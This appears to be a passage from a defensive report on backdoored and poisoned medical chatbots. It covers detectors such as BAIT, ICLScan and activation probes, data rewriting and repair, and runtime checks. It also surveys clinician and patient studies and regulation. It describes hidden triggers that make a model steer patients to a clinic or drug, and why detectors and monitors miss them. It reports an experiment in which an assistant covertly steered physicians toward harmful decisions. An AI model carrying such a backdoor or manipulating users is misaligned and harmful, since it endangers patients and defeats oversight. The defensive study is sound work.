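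Attackers can adapt to detectors they know about, so a clean scan becomes weaker evidence once the method is public.

### Searching for the attacker's answer with BAIT

*BAIT*, an older method by Shen, Cheng and colleagues, looks for the attacker's answer instead of the trigger. A model fine-tuned to write a fixed sentence after a trigger also learns the order of the words in that sentence. Given the first word, it may then complete the sentence even without the trigger.

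BAIT takes 20 ordinary prompts and tries every token in the model's vocabulary as the start of the reply. After most tokens, the continuation depends on the prompt. If some token leads to the same continuation after all 20 prompts, that continuation may be the attacker's sentence. The method scores a candidate sentence of m tokens by the average probability of its tokens:

Q = (1/m) × Σ p(token t | earlier tokens of the sentence, prompt)

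Here p is averaged over the 20 prompts. BAIT flags the model if the highest Q exceeds 0.9, according to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026).

Twenty prompts give only a rough estimate of each word's probability. In one backdoored Llama 2 model, the attacker's sentence began with "We have". With twenty prompts, the estimated probability of "have" after "We" was 0.17, lower than the 0.26 for "are". It settled at 0.68 with a few hundred prompts. BAIT therefore follows several possible words when the probabilities are close.

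The method needs the model's next-token probabilities but not its weights, so it can work on a commercial model if the provider reveals those probabilities. Shen and colleagues tested 153 models, three of them closed. They report an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five older methods they adapted. ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. It doesn't show how many backdoored models the method would miss, or how many clean ones it would wrongly flag, at a particular threshold.

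Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT and *ICLScan*, a method whose developers report near-perfect detection, on their own backdoored models. ICLScan puts examples of a newly invented trigger in the prompt and measures how readily the model learns it, since models with a backdoor tend to learn another more easily. The table gives each method's detection rate.

| Model | Backdoored versions | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
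|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

Both rival methods did worse here than in their developers' own tests. Microsoft's team had an interest in that outcome, and its BAIT figures are slightly odd. The unrounded rate for Phi-4-mini is 92.3%, which matches 12 models out of 13 but no whole number out of 12, so the team may have included a clean model in each group. A hospital should still expect any detector to do worse on unfamiliar models than in the paper that introduced it.

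BAIT also tended to find sentences that scored higher than the attacker's real one, so another language model had to judge which looked suspicious. This could be a serious problem with medical chatbots. A chatbot trained on AI-Medical-Chatbot would probably complete the dataset's stock line about consulting a specialist online once given the first few words, whatever the question, so BAIT could flag that line. The other language model might then pass a Larkfield referral because it looks as harmless as the stock line.

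ICLScan requires the tester to supply the suspected answer in advance. In the Microsoft team's tests, it detected none of the models that repeated the hostile sentence unless the tester supplied the full sentence. A hospital that suspects three local clinics could try each name, but a hospital with no suspects would have nothing to put in the prompt.

### Probes of a model's internal activations

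As a language model processes a text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token at every layer. A probe is a simple classifier that uses these numbers to estimate what the model is about to do. Running a probe requires access to the activations, which a hospital has with an open-weight model but usually not with a commercial one.

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tried this in 2024 on models from the *Sleeper Agents* experiments. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) describes how to build such a probe from general prompts labelled "true" or "false", none of which mentions a trigger. The researcher averages the activations for each label and subtracts one average from the other:

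u = (average for "true") − (average for "false")

The score of a new input is the dot product h · u, where h is its activation. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but in an example with only two, subtracting the average (1, 2) from the average (3, 1) gives u = (2, −1). An input with the activation (4, 1) then scores 4 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 7, while one with (1, 3) scores −1. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), MacDiarmid and colleagues' probes separated triggered from ordinary inputs with a ROC-AUC above 0.99.

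That figure is less helpful for a rare trigger than it sounds. Suppose ten of a million conversations in a year contain the trigger. A probe that catches all ten but wrongly flags 1% of the others would raise about 10,000 false alarms, or 1,000 for every real one. A probe also can't find a trigger before release unless one of the test conversations contains it, so the limits of sampling still apply.

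A general probe may miss a hidden referral for another reason. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) argues that these probes work because a deceptive model's output conflicts with what it represents internally as true. A chatbot that learned to recommend Larkfield from recorded consultations may have no such conflict. It has learned that doctors answer questions about eyes this way, and every medical statement in its reply is true. A probe trained on examples of the Larkfield referral might work better, but a hospital with those examples would already have found the backdoor.

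*LLM Forensics* (2026) examined activations in more detail with sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many separate patterns. Fixed triggers made models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters continue English text in French or German. Some patterns separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. But a pattern that detected the trigger didn't always control the change of language, so removing it might not remove the backdoor. The researchers knew the triggers from the start, so this kind of work is more useful for investigating a known backdoor than for finding one.

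*Discovering Backdoor Triggers* tried to recover triggers defined by meaning, such as the year being 2028, which are closer to a trigger such as "anything about eyes". Its methods search for a change to the model's activations that makes it perform the hidden action, then interpret that change to work out the trigger. They succeeded in toy models but failed in more realistic ones. For everyday medical subjects, a hospital would probably learn more by asking the model 50 questions on each subject and counting the names in the answers.

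### Rewriting the training data before use

A developer can also try to disrupt a backdoor without finding it. Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, had a language model rewrite every training example before fine-tuning, in the hope of removing the trigger or the harmful reply. In the open-book version of their method, the rewriting model also receives similar examples from a collection the developer trusts, which it can use as patterns for safe wording.

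They tested this in May 2026 on four general models and five kinds of backdoor. An attack counted as successful if a prompt with the trigger made the model give a harmful reply that its safety training should have prevented. The table gives the average attack success rate in percent. CROW changes the fine-tuning procedure, and CleanGen changes how the finished model selects words.

| Model | No defence | Open-book rewriting | Rewriting without trusted examples | Simple paraphrasing | CROW | CleanGen |
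|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 76.5 | 31.2 | 45.9 | 50.3 | 68.8 | 59.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 69.1 | 30.4 | 35.6 | 37.7 | 63.2 | 56.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 68.7 | 16.5 | 28.5 | 29.1 | 76.1 | 14.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.2 | 44.6 | 50.8 | 47.0 | 66.3 | 65.5 |
| Average | 74.6 | 30.7 | 40.2 | 41.0 | 68.6 | 49.0 |

Simple paraphrasing accounted for most of the benefit, reducing the average from 74.6% to 41.0%. Adding the trusted examples lowered it by another ten points. Halloran and Bhatt also prove that the open-book version is more likely to produce safe text than rewriting without examples, but not how much more likely. On Llama-3.1-8B, the attack still worked nearly half the time.

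In the test, rewriting the data and then training and testing a model took 6.5 minutes in total, compared with 4.7 minutes with no defence. CleanGen made the finished model take almost 100 times as long to produce its test answers, which would be hard to accept in a chatbot. Rewriting didn't lower the models' average scores on seven general benchmarks, and often raised them slightly.

Open-book rewriting also helped against poisoning without a trigger. Training on 5,000 examples, 2% of them malicious, raised Llama-3.1-8B's compliance with harmful requests from 2.1% to 72.0%. With rewriting, compliance still rose to 33.4%.

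These results probably overstate how well the method would work for a medical chatbot. The rewriting model had instructions to make text safe, and the poisoned replies in the experiment were openly harmful. A Larkfield referral is polite and medically sound, so a faithful rewrite would keep it. To prevent that, the developer would have to tell the rewriting model to remove all providers and links. For the counselling attacks, removing every mention of medication would also delete advice that some patients need.

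Rewriting could also introduce medical errors. If "an eye doctor should examine her today" becomes "she should see an eye doctor soon", the sentence is still fluent and a general benchmark wouldn't detect the change, but a chatbot trained on many such sentences might send a patient with a torn retina to hospital too late. A hospital that rewrites its data should have a doctor compare a sample of the new records with the originals, especially doses, warnings and how urgently the patient needs care.

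Halloran and Bhatt used a general dataset as the trusted collection and suggest that collections for particular fields might work better. A hospital could use consultations written by its own doctors, but if it has enough of these, it might do better to train on them directly. The rewriting model is also a source of risk. In the experiment it was an altered Llama model, and a hospital that downloaded a similar one would have to trust whoever altered it.

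### Repairing a backdoored chatbot

If a hospital finds a backdoor in an adapter it trained itself, the safest repair is usually to throw the adapter away. The base model's weights are unchanged, so the hospital can remove the suspicious records and train a new adapter on it. The training can be quick, but cleaning the data will take much longer. Retraining doesn't help if the backdoor is in the base model, or if someone else has merged an adapter into the weights and published only the result. The hospital then needs a different model or a way to repair this one.

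Further training on clean data does not reliably remove a backdoor. In experiments by Zhan and colleagues, it only weakened the backdoors. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a worse result from *Sleeper Agents*, where training a model against prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour made the backdoor harder to detect. A hospital that tried this and then saw only good answers might wrongly conclude that the backdoor was gone.

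More specialised training can do better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a method called targeted latent adversarial training, which removed backdoors more effectively in the models its developers tested, without knowledge of the trigger. During training, the method alters the model's activations to encourage a chosen kind of bad behaviour, and teaches the model to behave well anyway. The chatbot's developer therefore has to specify the bad behaviour, which is fairly easy for hostile or dangerous text. It is harder for a backdoor that makes the chatbot refer patients to a certain clinic, because the developer would need to know which clinic to train against.

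Once the hospital knows the attacker's answer, it can train the chatbot on contrary examples, in this case eye consultations in which the doctor names no clinic. Souly and colleagues needed few such examples to counter their German-language backdoor, but a referral triggered by a whole subject could need more, worded in as many ways as patients describe eye problems. The examples should also include patients who need a specialist, so that the chatbot doesn't stop referring people altogether.

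The hospital then has to test the repaired chatbot with the trigger, and a few good answers aren't enough. If the chatbot still recommended Larkfield in 8% of answers to eye questions, it would have about a 43% chance of answering ten such questions without recommending Larkfield. With 36 questions, the chance would fall to 5%. To rule out a remaining rate of 1% with the same confidence, the hospital would need about 300 eye questions.

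## Limiting the harm while a chatbot is in use

Even after testing and repairing its chatbot, a hospital can't rule out a backdoor, particularly one with a rare trigger, but it can use a program to check each reply before the patient sees it. This doesn't require knowing the trigger, because the attacker's answer has to appear in the reply to have any effect. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* describes a clinical trial in which software reviewed a chatbot's output before the user saw it.

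Llama Guard, a general safety filter, let most of Xia and colleagues' attacks through. A hospital can do better by checking for the things an attacker would want to promote, such as clinics, links and drugs.

### Referrals from a vetted directory

The simplest control is to stop the model from naming providers. When a woman describes flashes and specks in her vision, the model writes the medical advice and adds a short request for a same-day appointment with an eye specialist. A separate program searches a directory that hospital staff have approved and inserts the clinics that can see her. The program also deletes any provider name, telephone number or link that the model wrote. It should leave the rest of the reply, because she still needs to read that someone should examine her eye today.

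This would stop the Larkfield referral if Larkfield isn't in the directory, whether the trigger is common or rare. It also prevents some accidental errors. Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), describe a chatbot that gave a user in Britain part of an American telephone number and then recommended calling Australia's emergency line. Emergency numbers and crisis lines should therefore come from the directory too.

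Larkfield may belong in the directory, so the program has to choose between clinics without the model's help. It could list them by distance or by the first free appointment. A backdoored model could still send too many people to eye specialists, but this would be a poor way to promote Larkfield because its competitors would get referrals too. If the model caused 60 unnecessary referrals a week and the program divided them equally among three clinics, Larkfield would get 20 and its competitors 40.

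Whoever can edit the clinic directory controls every referral, without needing a trigger. An employee might add a friend's clinic, or a clinic might close and let its web address pass to someone else. The hospital can require two people to approve each change and can check the links regularly. At 30 seconds per entry, one person could read a directory of 300 clinics in two and a half hours, which is far easier than inspecting a model's weights. These checks don't help if the operator itself sells places in the directory, as Practice Fusion sold influence over its alerts.

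The directory also has no effect on advice that names no provider, such as a recommendation for a dangerous drug.

### Checking drugs against a formulary

Software can check the drugs in a chatbot's reply against a formulary and an interaction database, and hold back the reply if it finds a problem. A formulary is a hospital's or health system's list of approved medicines, often with the conditions for using each one. An interaction database lists drugs that are dangerous together. This drug check is narrower than Alber and colleagues' knowledge graph, which tested medical statements of every kind and flagged many harmless passages.

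The lookup would catch the combination of ibuprofen and warfarin that Yang and colleagues' poisoned models prescribed, provided the software had a record that the patient took warfarin. Patients often leave such things out. Of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, 16 began with only part of the relevant information, and in 7 of those the user supplied more later. An operator could have the chatbot ask about current medicines, allergies, pregnancy and kidney disease before it names any drug, and withhold the name if the patient doesn't answer.

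The check should rely on an outside database because even untampered models make mistakes about drug interactions. *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support* reports that models do well on common interactions but fail on rare ones and on guidelines published after their training. In simulated cases discussed in *Large Language Models for Adverse Drug Events*, GPT-4 missed several clinically significant interactions. That review recommends sending every alert to a clinician and never changing a patient's medication automatically. If no clinician is available, as may happen at night, the chatbot could leave out the drug and tell the patient to ask a pharmacist.

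Checking a chatbot's answers against a formulary can't reveal a preference among acceptable drugs. Fluoxetine, which Xia and colleagues' chatbots promoted, would be on most formularies. HealthDay's *Advertising Influences Large Language Models' Drug Choices* (2026) reports an experiment in which advertising produced such a preference. Omar and colleagues gave 12 models clinical cases and asked them to choose one of four named drugs. The models chose a given drug 35.0% of the time without advertising and 47.6% of the time when they had seen an advertisement for it. In four combinations of model and case, the rate rose from 0% to 100%. Advertising had no clear effect when the promoted drug was a suboptimal choice. The shift was therefore mostly towards drugs that a formulary would probably allow, and Omar said that the answers often appeared reasonable.

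These models reacted to advertisements rather than poisoned training data, but a formulary would have the same weakness against both. A hospital could partly address this by listing a preferred first drug for each condition and reviewing replies that recommend another. It could also bar patient-facing chatbots from naming prescription drugs, though they could still promote medication in general terms.

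### Counting what the chatbot recommends

Checking a thousand replies together may reveal a preference that is impossible to see in one. Software can count how often the chatbot recommends each clinic, drug and treatment, and alert someone when a count looks unusual. It should count recommendations in the model's original replies, before other controls change them, because 60 deleted links to Larkfield are a good reason to investigate even if no patient saw them.

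Consider a chatbot that has 500 conversations about eyes a week, in a hospital that expects it to name a certain clinic in 5% of them. If each conversation has the same independent chance of naming the clinic, the expected number of mentions and the standard deviation, a measure of how much the number normally varies, are

expected mentions = 500 × 0.05 = 25

standard deviation = √(500 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 4.9

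The clinic should therefore come up about 25 times a week, with a standard deviation of 4.9. A count of 60 would be (60 − 25)/4.9, or about seven standard deviations, above the expected number, which would almost never happen by chance.

Real counts vary more than the formula predicts, because one worried patient may start ten conversations and a chatbot tends to answer similar questions in the same way. A hospital with several months of records should use the variation in those records instead.

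It also has to decide how large a rise to investigate. If it tracks 1,000 combinations of name and subject, each as common as this one, and investigates whenever a weekly count reaches 35, two standard deviations above normal, chance will cause roughly 30 false alarms a week. Raising the threshold to 45 reduces this to about one every two months, but would usually miss a backdoor that adds only ten mentions a week. Adding up the counts over several weeks helps detect small, steady increases.

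Counting the treatments mentioned in tens of thousands of chatbot answers is practical. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) extracted 494,328 mentions of treatments and other interventions from 35,055 answers about mental health by 41 models. In 8.8% of these mentions, the model advised against the intervention, so a program that only searched for names would count some warnings as recommendations. Only 40.2% of all mentions matched an option on the lists prepared for another part of the study. Many of the rest were drug classes, brand names and support organisations, which a hospital would miss if it counted only the names it had thought of in advance.

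### Choosing the expected number

The example depends on the 5% baseline. The previous month's rate is a natural baseline when a hospital updates its chatbot, but if the backdoor was there from the chatbot's first day in use, that rate already includes the attacker's referrals.

The hospital's own doctors are another possible standard, but chatbots recommend more of almost everything. TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* reports a study in which 20 models recommended prescriptions and specialist referrals two to five times as often as the physicians who had seen the patients. Suppose doctors refer 100 of 500 eye patients and send 25 of them to Larkfield, while a chatbot refers 240 and sends 60 there. Both send a quarter of their referrals to Larkfield, so the chatbot favours Larkfield no more than the doctors do, though it may be referring too many people.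 Comparing Larkfield's share of referrals instead of its share of conversations avoids a false alarm.

A third option is to give the same questions to other models. A strong preference in one model isn't suspicious in itself. In *Curbside Chatbots*, the most popular option appeared in at least half of the answers for 17 of the combinations of condition and treatment type. If several unrelated models share the preference, ordinary medical knowledge is the likely explanation. This comparison works better for drugs and therapies than for a local eye clinic that doesn't appear in most models' training data.

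### Rare triggers and honest explanations

Counting mentions can't find a rare trigger. If the trigger appears in one of every 50,000 conversations, a service with 500 eye conversations a week would get one extra mention of Larkfield about every two years. That is too few to notice in a weekly count that normally rises or falls by 5. Checking each reply against the vetted directory would still remove the name.

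When a count rises, the cause is often harmless. A competing clinic may have closed, Larkfield may have opened a second branch, or a local news story about glaucoma may have changed which patients are writing in. A new version of the chatbot might name clinics more often. If the hospital rents a commercial model, the provider may be selling advertising. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) notes that OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026. A hospital that accused Larkfield of an attack before checking these explanations could seriously damage an innocent business.

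The date of the rise can help identify its cause. A rise in a week without an update suggests that something other than the weights changed, such as the patients' questions, the directory or the chatbot's standing instructions. If the rise came with an update, the hospital can put the same 500 questions to the old and new versions. It can then run the new model with the old instructions, and the old model with the new ones, to see which change matters. If the new model favours Larkfield under both sets of instructions, the weights are the likely cause and someone should search the training data.

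### Whether doctors would notice

An experiment from October 2026 gives strong reason to doubt that hospitals can do without some of these controls by having a doctor read the chatbot's advice and make the decision. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (2026), Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues recruited 225 physicians from 42 countries and eight disciplines, all with expertise in neurocritical care, the intensive treatment of brain injuries and other neurological emergencies. The physicians made a series of diagnosis and treatment decisions on anonymised cases with a chatbot's help.

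Each physician unknowingly used the same model under two conditions. The researchers had instructed the model to steer the physician towards correct options in the aligned condition and towards harmful ones in the adversarial condition. Experts had agreed beforehand which options were correct and which were harmful. The results cover 2,485 decisions that the model was instructed to influence.

| | Aligned assistant | Adversarial assistant |
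|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 | 190 |

The adjusted difference in harmful decisions was 47 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 43 to 51). More experienced physicians were not clearly better protected. Of the 190 physicians who made a harmful decision with the adversarial assistant, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. Only two physicians reported suspecting systematic steering or manipulation.

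Barrit and colleagues posted the study as a preprint on medRxiv on 7 October, before journal peer review. They told the model to mislead the physicians and did not plant a backdoor, so the experiment shows what happens when an assistant argues for a harmful option, but not how often a backdoored model would do so. A small model with a hidden referral might argue much less persuasively. But a backdoor with a rare trigger would give each doctor only one or two bad answers, making a pattern harder to notice.

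The physicians made harmful decisions 2% of the time with the aligned assistant, which steered them towards the right answer. Their unaided rate was probably higher, so the adversarial assistant probably raised the rate of harmful decisions by less than 47 percentage points compared with having no assistant. Even so, nearly half of the decisions made with the adversarial assistant were harmful, so the usual assurance that a clinician makes the final decision looks weak.

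Physicians do better against advice that is wrong but not malicious. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 American critical care physicians imperfect recommendations on six complex treatment decisions. Those who received simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, whereas they would have done so 31.8% of the time if they had always followed the advice. The system made mistakes but was not designed to cause harm or to persuade. This may explain why its users resisted more, but the cases and the definitions of a good decision also differed.

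Training doctors to be sceptical doesn't seem to solve the problem. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received suggestions with deliberate errors still scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received sound ones. We also can't rely on doctors to learn from what happens to their patients. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI system wrongly classified some patients as especially sensitive to a drug. Most physicians gave those patients more doses and then judged the drug to be more effective in them, regardless of how reliable they thought the system was.

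Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* summarises a study of nearly 800 people who used an AI system for skin conditions. Experienced physicians resisted its errors better than laypeople did, but they resisted less well when they saw its answer before forming their own. Hospitals could therefore ask doctors to record a provisional decision before the chatbot shows its advice. This may help and would take little effort, but nobody seems to have tested whether it protects doctors when the chatbot keeps generating arguments afterwards.

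### Whether patients would notice

Patients have less to judge the advice by. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios written by doctors, such as one in which a student suddenly develops a severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

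The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3% when they were given the full scenarios directly. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the people who used the models, and named relevant conditions more often.

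The loss came partly from what people told the chatbot and partly from what they did with its answers. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of the conversations, about twice as often as users included one in their final answers. On average a model suggested 2.21 conditions, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were correct, barely better than if users had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random. Some users explained their choices by how the chatbot came across, and one said that it "seemed pretty confident".

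The study shows that people had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones even when both appeared in the same conversation. It doesn't measure whether patients would detect a backdoor, because nobody had tampered with these models. A Larkfield patient would find it even harder to recognize a bad suggestion, because she sees one plausible recommendation and has nothing to compare it with. Marvin Kopka, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Berlin, told Live Science in *'Rectal garlic insertion for immune support'* that people without expertise have "no way to judge" whether a chatbot's output is correct.

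The same results are slightly reassuring, since people who ignore a chatbot's good advice may ignore its bad advice too. But following a booking link is much easier than weighing up three possible diagnoses, so more patients might do it. The models are also old, as the team collected its data between August and October 2024. Newer models may give better explanations, which would help patients use good advice but could also make poisoned advice more convincing.

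Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with language models playing the patients. The simulated patients did better than the real ones, naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their results barely predicted how people did in the same scenarios. This is a reason to be cautious about Xia and colleagues' counselling experiments, in which every patient was simulated. It is also a reason for hospitals to include real people when they test whether patients notice steering.

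Patient satisfaction surveys are unlikely to reveal a backdoor. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about decisions such as choosing a weight-loss drug or dealing with low self-esteem. Two of the three advisers had a hidden objective to promote a worse option, and they shifted people's preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. In the emotional decisions, 86.5% of participants called one of the misleading advisers helpful, compared with 87.2% for the neutral one. In the financial decisions, the figures were 86.8% and 97.5%, but a hospital with a single chatbot would have no neutral adviser for comparison and would probably consider 86.8% a good result.

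Some participants mentioned possible ulterior motives without being asked. A hospital could therefore give patients an easy way to report that a chatbot seemed to be selling something, and sort the reports by clinic and drug. Five such complaints about Larkfield in a month would justify a closer look at the counts, even if the other 395 eye patients were satisfied.

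## What clinical safety assurance asks for and would need to check

Safety assurance is the evidence and argument that a clinical product is acceptably safe for a stated use. A hospital can vet its training data, search for triggers and check every reply, but few rules require it to. Several official texts on safety assurance now mention poisoned data, but none of the main ones prescribes a test that would find the Larkfield referral.

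### FDA's advice on AI-enabled devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that meets the legal definition of a medical device. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, the FDA's January 2025 draft advice for companies that want to sell devices containing AI, lists data poisoning among the security risks. It also mentions attackers who embed backdoors during training or use skewed fine-tuning data to make a biased model worse.

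FDA suggests that developers guard against poisoning by authenticating and cleaning their data, looking for anomalies and using cryptographic hashes, or digital fingerprints. Hashes don't help if the Larkfield referrals were already in the dataset when it was hashed, and anomaly checks may miss them among thousands of genuine referrals.

FDA also asks for at least two security tests. In fuzz testing, a tester sends malformed input to see whether the software fails. In penetration testing, a tester tries to break in. Neither is likely to find a backdoor, because a trigger such as a message about a sore eye is well formed and the attacker doesn't need to break in.

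The advice on ordinary performance testing may be more useful here. FDA wants developers to test a model on data independent of its training data. Suppose a clinic sets aside a tenth of AI-Medical-Chatbot, trains on the rest, and scores the chatbot by how closely its answers match the doctors' replies. If someone has poisoned the dataset, the reserved tenth contains Larkfield referrals too, and the chatbot gets a higher score for repeating them. The clinic can avoid this problem by testing the chatbot on questions and reference answers written by its own doctors.

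None of this is compulsory, because the document is still a draft and FDA explains that "should" in its guidance means a recommendation. The draft was once on FDA's B-list of lower-priority guidance. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finishing it is now among the agency's top priorities for the next 12 months, as is a first draft of advice on generative AI.

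Companies already have to answer questions about poisoning. *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, reports a dramatic increase in the FDA's security questions about AI devices, including some that never connect to the internet. The firm advises on these applications, so it has a commercial reason to stress the trend, but it also sees the questions first-hand.

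The binding US law is more general. Section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers devices whose software can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that makers of these devices need processes that give reasonable assurance of security, and a plan for vulnerabilities that appear after the product is on sale. Makers must also supply a list of software components. A training dataset isn't software, so a complete list could omit it.

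FDA's general cybersecurity guidance helps companies comply with section 524B. The agency revised the guidance in February 2026, but DLA Piper (2026) describes the changes as minor and mainly intended to match new quality management rules. The advice on poisoning is in FDA's AI guidance, which is still a draft.

### FDA's questions about generative AI

The FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, but as of June 2026 apparently none that uses generative AI, according to the Congressional Research Service. In March the FDA gave a patient-facing application from RecovryAI "breakthrough" status, which is meant to speed up development and review but does not permit sale. A clinic therefore has no authorised chatbot whose evidence it could use as a model.

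In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments, due by 19 October, on *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which sets no requirements. Several of the document's ideas, as summarised in Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), would affect how a developer looks for a backdoor.

Clinical safety assurance asks for tests of the finished product as patients would use it, not just the underlying model. That makes sense for backdoors, since the one Hu and colleagues planted became visible only after clean fine-tuning. It also asks that risk be judged partly by how far an answer directs someone's actions. An answer can be directive without the word "should", and adding "talk to your doctor" may not change that. By this reasoning, a Larkfield booking link directs the patient even if a disclaimer follows it.

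FDA also asks whether developers of general models could voluntarily send it confidential files about, for example, the origin of their training data. Companies that build medical products on those models could then refer to the files, but would remain responsible for their own products. This could work for a model from Google or Meta, but it would do little for a clinic that uses an adapter from an anonymous account, because the account's owner probably has no such file and no reason to prepare one.

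The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that FDA has suggested this trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it. The trade would be more reasonable for a backdoor triggered by everyday words than for one with a rare trigger, which monitoring would almost certainly miss.

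### The EU, the UK and NIST

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act legally requires providers of high-risk AI systems to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate training data (data poisoning) or pre-trained components. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually counts as high-risk, because EU medical device law requires an outside body to assess it. Article 15 does not prescribe a particular test.

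Article 15 also concerns attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system. A vendor that sold referrals to Larkfield, as Practice Fusion sold influence over its alerts, would be unlikely to count as an unauthorised third party in its own product. Other laws would apply to such a deal, but a developer could follow Article 15 carefully without ever checking for one.

These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products already covered by their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

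In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) applies the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which require a device to be safe but have no specific requirements on poisoned data. In 2021 the MHRA, FDA and Health Canada jointly published non-binding principles for machine learning in medical devices, which include protecting the authenticity and integrity of data.

Two NHS standards for England fit the problem better, although their 2018 versions don't mention poisoning either. DCB0129 applies to organisations that make health software, and DCB0160 applies to those that deploy it. Both require a qualified clinician to oversee safety, a hazard log, and a safety case, which is an evidence-based argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. A clinic that builds its own chatbot would have to meet both standards. Its hazard log can include "The chatbot sends patients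 to a provider for a hidden reason".

The British government's voluntary code of practice on AI security, from January 2025, recommends that developers record where public data came from and how they used it, because they will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. A safety team can take definitions from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, which treats backdoor poisoning as a separate category.

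| Text | Names data poisoning? | Whom it binds | Evidence it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA's draft on AI devices | Yes, and backdoors | Nobody, but it advises companies applying to sell devices | Risk analysis, fuzz and penetration tests, description of data controls |
| Section 524B (US) | No | Makers of devices that can connect to the internet | Security processes, plan for vulnerabilities, list of software components |
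| Article 15, EU AI Act | Yes | Providers of high-risk systems, from August 2028 for medical devices | Suitable measures against attack, with no set test |
| Medical Devices Regulations 2002 (UK) | No | Device manufacturers | General evidence of safety and performance |
| DCB0129 and DCB0160 (England) | No | Makers and users of health software | Hazard log and safety case |
| UK code on AI security | Yes | Nobody | Records of public data, hashes of model files |
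| NIST taxonomy | Yes, and backdoors | Nobody | None |

### Chatbots outside the rules

US law excludes software from the definition of a device if its only purpose is to encourage a healthy lifestyle and it is unrelated to treating or preventing disease, as Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) explains. Under this exclusion, an app that offers company and breathing exercises to stressed people could reach users without FDA review.

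Such an app could still contain Xia and colleagues' counselling backdoor and suggest fluoxetine to someone who writes that they are extremely desperate. The exclusion depends on the developer's intended use, and the developer never meant the app to treat depression. The company that runs the app would have to answer for the harm under consumer protection and negligence law, probably after it had happened.

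A second exclusion covers some software that advises health professionals, if they can independently review the basis for each recommendation. A chatbot for patients doesn't qualify, but one for doctors might, even though a doctor who reviews the medical reasons for a drug can't see the poisoned dialogues that trained the model to recommend it. The physicians who worked with Barrit and colleagues' adversarial assistant rarely suspected steering, so the review this exclusion relies on seems hard to do well. FDA updated its policies on both exclusions in January 2026, in *General Wellness* (2026) and *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The Congressional Research Service describes the changes as somewhat deregulatory.

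Research models are a third gap. The EU's AI Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, and many medical adapters on Hugging Face come with a warning against clinical use. A clinic that uses a research model with patients gives it a medical purpose, and the exemption no longer applies. The clinic can also expect little help from an uploader who warned against clinical use.

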